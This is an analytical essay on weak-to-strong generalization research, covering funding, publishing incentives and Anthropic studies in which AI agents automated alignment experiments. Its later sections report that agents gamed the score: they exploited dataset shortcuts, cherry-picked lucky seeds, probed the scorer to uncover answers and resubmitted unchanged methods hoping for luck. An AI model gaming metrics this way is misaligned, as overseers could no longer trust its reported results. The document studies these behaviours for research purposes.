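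Weak-to-strong generalization came first in the call's list of research directions, with the question "Can we understand and control how strong models generalize from weak supervision". Variants, theory and disanalogy tests could all help to answer it. The list ended with a broad category that included "evals and testbeds", which could also cover building a better experiment. The call did not mention disanalogies, so a newcomer who read only the call would not have learned that the paper put fixing them first.

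The size of the grants didn't push anyone toward cheap variants either. At the five-year cloud rate, $75,000 would pay for about 200 studies, each comparing five methods on 22 datasets. It would also pay for pretraining two matched 2.8-billion-parameter models to test for leakage, which takes about 13,600 GPU-hours and costs around $25,000. A one-year project would pay higher short-term rates, but a single graduate student with a fellowship could still afford the test.

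The announcement describes what OpenAI wanted to fund before it had chosen any projects. A list of grantees would show whether some of them tested disanalogies. Judging whether OpenAI favored variants would also require knowing which applications it rejected, because it could not fund tests that nobody proposed.

In the December 2023 talk, Burns announced $7 million in grants, plus prizes worth over $2 million for the strongest follow-up research done within a year. According to a note now posted with the talk, OpenAI later dropped the prizes and moved the money into the grants program, so no variant paper won one. Depending on the rules, the prizes would probably have favored projects that produce a comparable score quickly. Grants pay people before they have results, so moving the money removed some of the pressure to produce scores quickly.

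### Other reasons to write a variant

Cost partly explains why there are so few disanalogy tests, but it doesn't explain why researchers have neglected the cheap ones. Three other explanations don't assume that reviewers or funders were biased.

First, the people who created the design made variants look easy. OpenAI's call promised "lots of low-hanging fruit". In the talk, Burns listed better analogies before better methods, but first used the phrase when discussing methods, and suggested borrowing ideas from robustness research. Burns later applied the phrase to all three areas of future work. On analogies, the talk gave one example of a disanalogy and didn't suggest how to fix it. Burns and colleagues' paper is more balanced because it proposes several experiments on the analogy, but its advice on methods is very easy to act on. It lists properties that a good solution should have: the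 student should disagree with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, the answer should be natural to the student, and the student's answers should be consistent with one another. A researcher can turn each property into a term in a loss function and try it the same week.

Second, researchers tend to do what they already know how to do. Burns told the audience that they did not need to care about alignment to find the problem interesting. That was good recruiting, and it brought in people trained to design loss functions and prove theorems, who then wrote papers that did those things. The arrival of many learning theorists would explain why theory is the largest group in the tally, but an incentive that favored small improvements in PGR would not.

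The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of who works on what in the field, estimates that the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers work on weak-to-strong generalization. By a rough count, the tally has more than 35 contributors, so most of them must work on the subject part-time or fall outside what the review counts as AI safety. The review says the research aims to find methods better than RLHF and measure where weak oversight breaks down. The first two outputs it lists are a paper on scaling laws for oversight and Goel and colleagues' study of shared errors, neither of which is a method variant. People who think of themselves as safety researchers may do more of the testing, but two papers are weak evidence for that.

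Third, disanalogy tests are harder to interpret. If a new loss function raises the PGR from 0.4 to 0.5 on the same models and data, everyone agrees on what happened, even if they disagree about whether it matters. By contrast, the pattern that Yang and colleagues called deception also has a simpler explanation. A reviewer who sees both explanations will reasonably ask for more experiments. Disanalogy tests would therefore be harder to publish even with perfectly fair reviewers, because the same amount of work yields a less certain conclusion. This would not count as bias under the claim as stated, since the two papers would not be equally good by the usual standards. A critic could answer that those standards are the problem because they favor a precise answer to a minor question over a rough answer to an important one.

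These explanations, together with cost, are enough to account for the pattern in the tally. The evidence makes it more likely that few people wrote disanalogy tests than that many did and conferences rejected them. It does not rule out that researchers avoided the tests because they expected trouble with reviewers. Unwritten papers have no reviews, so interviewing the researchers would be a better way to find out than searching more conference records.

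### The case for conferences, and a new journal

Much alignment research appears first, and sometimes only, on blogs and online forums, where a writer can raise a question about the analogy without running an experiment. Academic publishing has the advantage that reviewers can ask for experiments, as the dispute over SEAM shows. Before the reviews, nobody could tell whether the decision trees were useful or whether any prompt that asked the strong model to think would have done as well. The reviewer's demand led to a test, in which SEAM beat the best simple prompt by about nine points.

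The same reviewer objected to the explanation that rival methods did badly because the strong model did not understand human values. The reviewer argued for a simpler explanation, that the model had copied its supervisor's errors. Li and colleagues changed their wording. Forum readers often make similar objections, but a writer can ignore them and the post will stay up.

In a related argument for bringing in academics, Burns said that theoretical work on superhuman oversight lacked the repeated experiment and measurement that had driven progress in machine learning. Academic groups are used to working this way. Discussing disanalogies at length without measuring them would leave the field no better off than measuring PGR and ignoring the disanalogies.

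Work published outside conferences can be just as careful. EleutherAI reported more failed ideas in its blog post than most conference papers do, and it was probably more skeptical of its own best result than a reviewer would have required. Conference reviewers also work mainly within a paper's experimental design. They are good at checking whether method A beats method B under that design, but less good at asking whether anyone should use it to learn about superhuman oversight.

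The Alignment Journal is a peer-reviewed, open-access journal that aims to provide expert review of alignment research. It accepts preprints at any time and in any format. It pays reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, and publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper. Its advisory board includes Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two of the researchers who first proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems.

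Several of these rules address the problems described above. Without a conference deadline, a reviewer can ask for an experiment that takes two months. Paying reviewers may get them to spend the extra hours needed to think through an analogy. The published summary may matter most, because people who read the SEAM paper see the improvement over the baselines but have to find the reviews to learn that an expert thought the setup broke an important analogy. A summary could put that doubt next to the result, giving researchers a reason to address it and showing other groups what to test next.

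It is too early to know whether this will change what people write. The journal's home page lists four papers under review: a condition for safely delegating approval to AI reviewers, a model of how imperfect goals lead to catastrophe, a theorem about agents' knowledge of their environment, and a review of the limitations of more than twenty proposed ways to control superintelligent AI. None is a weak-to-strong experiment. The papers need nine reviewers in total, and the journal has found three so far.

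## When AI agents run the same experiments

Weak-to-strong experiments suit AI agents for much the same reasons they suit small labs. An agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the results and decides what to try next, without a person approving each step. It makes progress only if results arrive quickly and it can tell good results from bad ones. A weak-to-strong run takes an hour or two, and a script turns the outcome into one number.

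In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls research of this kind "number-go-up" because people judge it mainly by whether a metric improved. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they have to judge whether a hypothesis fits the data, and in conceptual research they have little to rely on except careful thought. Metrics are the easiest to check, so developers will probably automate number-go-up research first. Most method variants are research of this kind. A disanalogy test is closer to normal science because somebody has to work out what the result means.

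### Nine agents and a scoring service

In the study that Wen and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2026, agents ran the whole research process. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B, the student was Qwen3-4B, and the task was to pick the better of two chat responses. The agents tried to beat a PGR of 0.23, which two of the researchers had reached after seven days of tuning earlier methods.

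Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then continued the work. Each had an isolated workspace and the researchers' code for the earlier methods, and all of them shared a forum for posting findings and a store of code. The agents had no access to the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a scoring service, which returned the PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. They left the rest open because prescribing a workflow had made agents do worse in earlier trials.

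The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days and 800 agent-hours. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents and the researchers did not compete on equal terms. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid human researchers in a later study, those hours would cost $16,800, close to what the agents cost. The researchers were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. The study is strong evidence that agents can search this space well for the price of a few weeks of human work. We can infer little from it about how people would have done with the same freedom and hours.

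Much of what the agents tried resembles the methods in the variant papers. Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into eleven families, including loss functions, data filtering, ensembles and self-training. They called one idea, overlap density, "alien", but Shin and colleagues proposed a data-selection method of that name in 2024.

### Deciding which labels to believe

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how far to trust each of the supervisor's labels. It works as follows:

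1. Before any training, ask the strong model which of the two responses is better, using several differently worded prompts and both orders. Record how strongly it prefers one response.
2. For each pair of responses, note the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference changes with the wording, and whether the two models agree.
3. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on pairs with these features. There are no correct labels to count errors against, so the method picks the error rates that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable.
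4. Combine the strong model's preference with the supervisor's label to get a new label.
5. Train the student on the new labels, use its predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates, and recompute the labels. Do this twice.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. If the two responses are A and B,

odds that A is better = strong model's odds for A × P(supervisor's label if A is better) / P(supervisor's label if B is better)

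Suppose the strong model gives an 80% probability that A is better, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the supervisor chooses B. On pairs like this one, the supervisor chooses B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. The new odds are 4 × 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 2.3, so the new label gives A a probability of 70%, even though the supervisor chose B. If a more reliable supervisor chose B 10% of the time when A is better and 90% of the time when B is better, the odds would be 0.44 and A's probability would be 31%.

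The method therefore needs a strong model that already has preferences. If the strong model were at 50% in the first example, A would get 36% and the supervisor's choice would stand. Claude Sonnet 4's faint preferences caused this problem in the production trial.

### Other datasets and a production model

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' chat-preference methods on two new tasks, checking solutions to mathematics problems and checking code. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, where the result was about double the human-tuned baseline. The other method recovered 75% on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on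 code.

The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 improved results by 0.5 points, which is within noise. Accounts differ on which method was tested. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this under a headline about results that vanished in production. The technical report identifies it as the method explained above, which scored 0.78, not the top score of 0.97. The top-scoring method might have done better in the trial or failed as well.

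Agents that test ideas on small models can also discard some too early. Wen and colleagues report that ideas involving reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones.

### How the agents exploited the score

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR without solving the problem. Some used shortcuts in the datasets. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the weak supervisor. In coding, agents grouped the solutions by which model had probably written them, since some models were right more often. They also ran the code to see whether it worked. Others trained many copies with different random seeds, kept the one that scored best by chance and used it to train the next generation. Agents also changed individual predictions and watched how the score moved, which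 revealed the correct answers to a few questions.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the exploits, although they had worked hard to make the datasets resistant, for example by balancing right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Some shortcuts on mathematics and code even passed the tests on data from other sources, because that data contained the same patterns.

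Human researchers work with the same kind of score, often on public datasets whose answers anyone can download. The agents' behavior is not evidence that people cheat, but published results can be distorted in the same way without any cheating. If 30 groups each try five variants on one dataset and publish what works, the best published result is the best of 150 attempts and is probably partly due to luck. Agents leave a record of every failed attempt, whereas journal readers never see the human groups' failed attempts.

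The remedy for both people and agents is to test the finished method on a dataset they did not use while developing it. Wen and colleagues reached this conclusion for agents, and their transfer results show why. If a paper reports only SciQ scores after months of tuning on SciQ, readers cannot tell whether the method would score 0.94 on another dataset or make things worse there.

Searching by score does not always lead to gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search for better research agents. The gains showed no sign of overfitting to the score used for selection. The selected agents also gamed their measurements less on the separate task of speeding up GPU programs. The researchers checked this by using the programs in real training runs and measuring how much of the speedup remained. They could not identify which changes to the agents were responsible.

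### Agents that settle on the same idea

Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without separate starting directions. These agents soon concentrated on a few approaches such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still reached just under 0.7, almost triple the human baseline, but they progressed more slowly than the directed team and finished well below it.

The researchers tracked the narrowing with Shannon entropy, which is higher when the agents spread more evenly over the families of methods:

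entropy = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the share of agents working on each family. Nine agents on nine different families have an entropy of 3.2 bits. If six of them work on self-training and three on ensembles, it falls to 0.9. The directed team kept its variety for longer. With only one team in each condition, though, chance could explain some of the difference in PGR.

The agents were copies of a single model reading each other's posts, so they are only an analogy for the variant literature, in which many groups started from one paper and one code release and then changed the same few parts. Those academic groups have different training and different reasons for choosing a topic. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated than human research because agents share their weights, data and training. They worry that people will then count several studies with the same hidden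 flaw as independent evidence.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In the follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. The agents trained small open models for about 30 minutes per attempt and tried to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks at once.

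The score was stricter than a PGR. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. Before training, agents had to write a short paper describing the method, and another AI model checked the code against it.

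The best methods improved all ten behaviors. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure in Petri, a tool with which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior in another. When agents optimized a single benchmark instead of several, the result did not generalize, which is a concern for research that relies on one score.

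For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas on seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the human participants could not test and revise their ideas, and because the score was a geometric mean across benchmarks, overlooking one benchmark could bring it to zero. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

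Anthropic illustrated the comparison with deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, averaged over six proposals. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 62% to 71%. One person's unrevised idea therefore came fairly close to the best of about 150 attempts by agents, and picking the best of 150 noisy scores somewhat overstates the agents' performance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

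Instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected methods, a side effect that the headline results don't show. On five problems the drop was 9.5 to 12 points, according to an appendix to the first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The methods still passed the check on general abilities because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be noise, but if the methods had no effect, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 times, or somewhat more often because the tests share questions. The revised paper describes general capability as "largely" preserved.

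An AI monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the flagged attempts became a reported result.

The follow-up complicates the earlier finding about separate directions. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique, and on power seeking 95% did, yet scores kept rising. Starting agents from a human-written idea made no clear difference in a comparison of 30 runs with such ideas and 30 without. Giving each of five agents a different human idea made no clear difference either. This may be because all the agents had read the same survey of earlier methods, so they already had a good starting point.

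In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, its best dataset of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This went much better than the earlier production trial, perhaps because the agent worked directly on the production model instead of transferring a method from small models. However, the 65% was measured with the same kind of Petri audit that the agent was optimizing for.

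### What is left for small labs

Anthropic argues that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. On this view, people should spend their time finding scores that agents can improve without overfitting. The follow-up gives this argument some support, since human ideas for methods added little, but the benchmarks people chose determined whether the agents' methods worked elsewhere.

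A lab can turn a disanalogy test into a better score for agents to optimize. It could test each method on an ordinary student and on a student trained to imitate its supervisor, then take the geometric mean of the two results. A method that recovered 90% of the gap with the first student and 10% with the second would score 0.3, compared with 0.5 under an ordinary average. To score well, agents would have to look for methods that still work when the student has been trained to imitate its supervisor.

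The best evidence that people are still needed for such work comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, along with six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible hypotheses, then dismissed them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. When automated reviewers criticized the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Both runs used less than half of the model budget.

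A disanalogy test requires these skills, because researchers must decide what evidence would settle a question and start again when the design cannot provide it. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. A second run on one of the questions, with a different company's model, failed in nearly all the same ways. Newer models may do better, so any advantage people have in designing tests may be temporary. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating empirical alignment research in general, including the parts without a score.

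Small teams can already do this work. Canavan and colleagues, who included participants in two research training programs, built datasets on which no existing technique was reliable. *BAITBENCH* (2026), funded by a mentoring program for alignment research, measures whether agents take optional shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks.

Whether a small lab can use agents depends mostly on money. The first study cost $18,000, about 50 times as much as the five-method comparison sketched earlier, and most academics in the 2024 survey had no budget for cloud computing. The follow-up was far cheaper. Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 in model fees, and 150 half-hour training runs take 75 GPU-hours plus scoring. Anthropic has released the code for both studies. A lab with four good GPUs could probably afford one such search, as long as a company keeps selling it access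 to a capable model.

Designing good tests is also harder than Anthropic's argument might suggest. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into three datasets, and agents found ways around two of them. A small lab may not notice such flaws without agents of its own. Having agents try to cheat on a test before the lab publishes it is a good use of a small agent budget.

Method papers by human researchers are still useful because they give agents techniques to build on. The agents in the follow-up mostly refined published techniques, and in one comparison on sycophancy, removing the survey of earlier work cut the share of the gap they closed from 29% to 21%. That comparison had only one run per condition, but the result fits the rest of the study.

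The strongest reason for a student to write a variant may be what the student learns from doing it, whatever the result. Someone who has never tuned a baseline, or watched a promising gain disappear with a new seed, is unlikely to design a test that catches a poorly tuned baseline or a gain that depends on the seed. A student could learn much of this by rerunning one of the agents' published methods on new models and data, and comparing it with properly tuned older methods. The field also needs such reruns, because two of the three researchers behind the follow-up had worked on the original study, and the follow-up did not repeat the weak-to-strong experiment.
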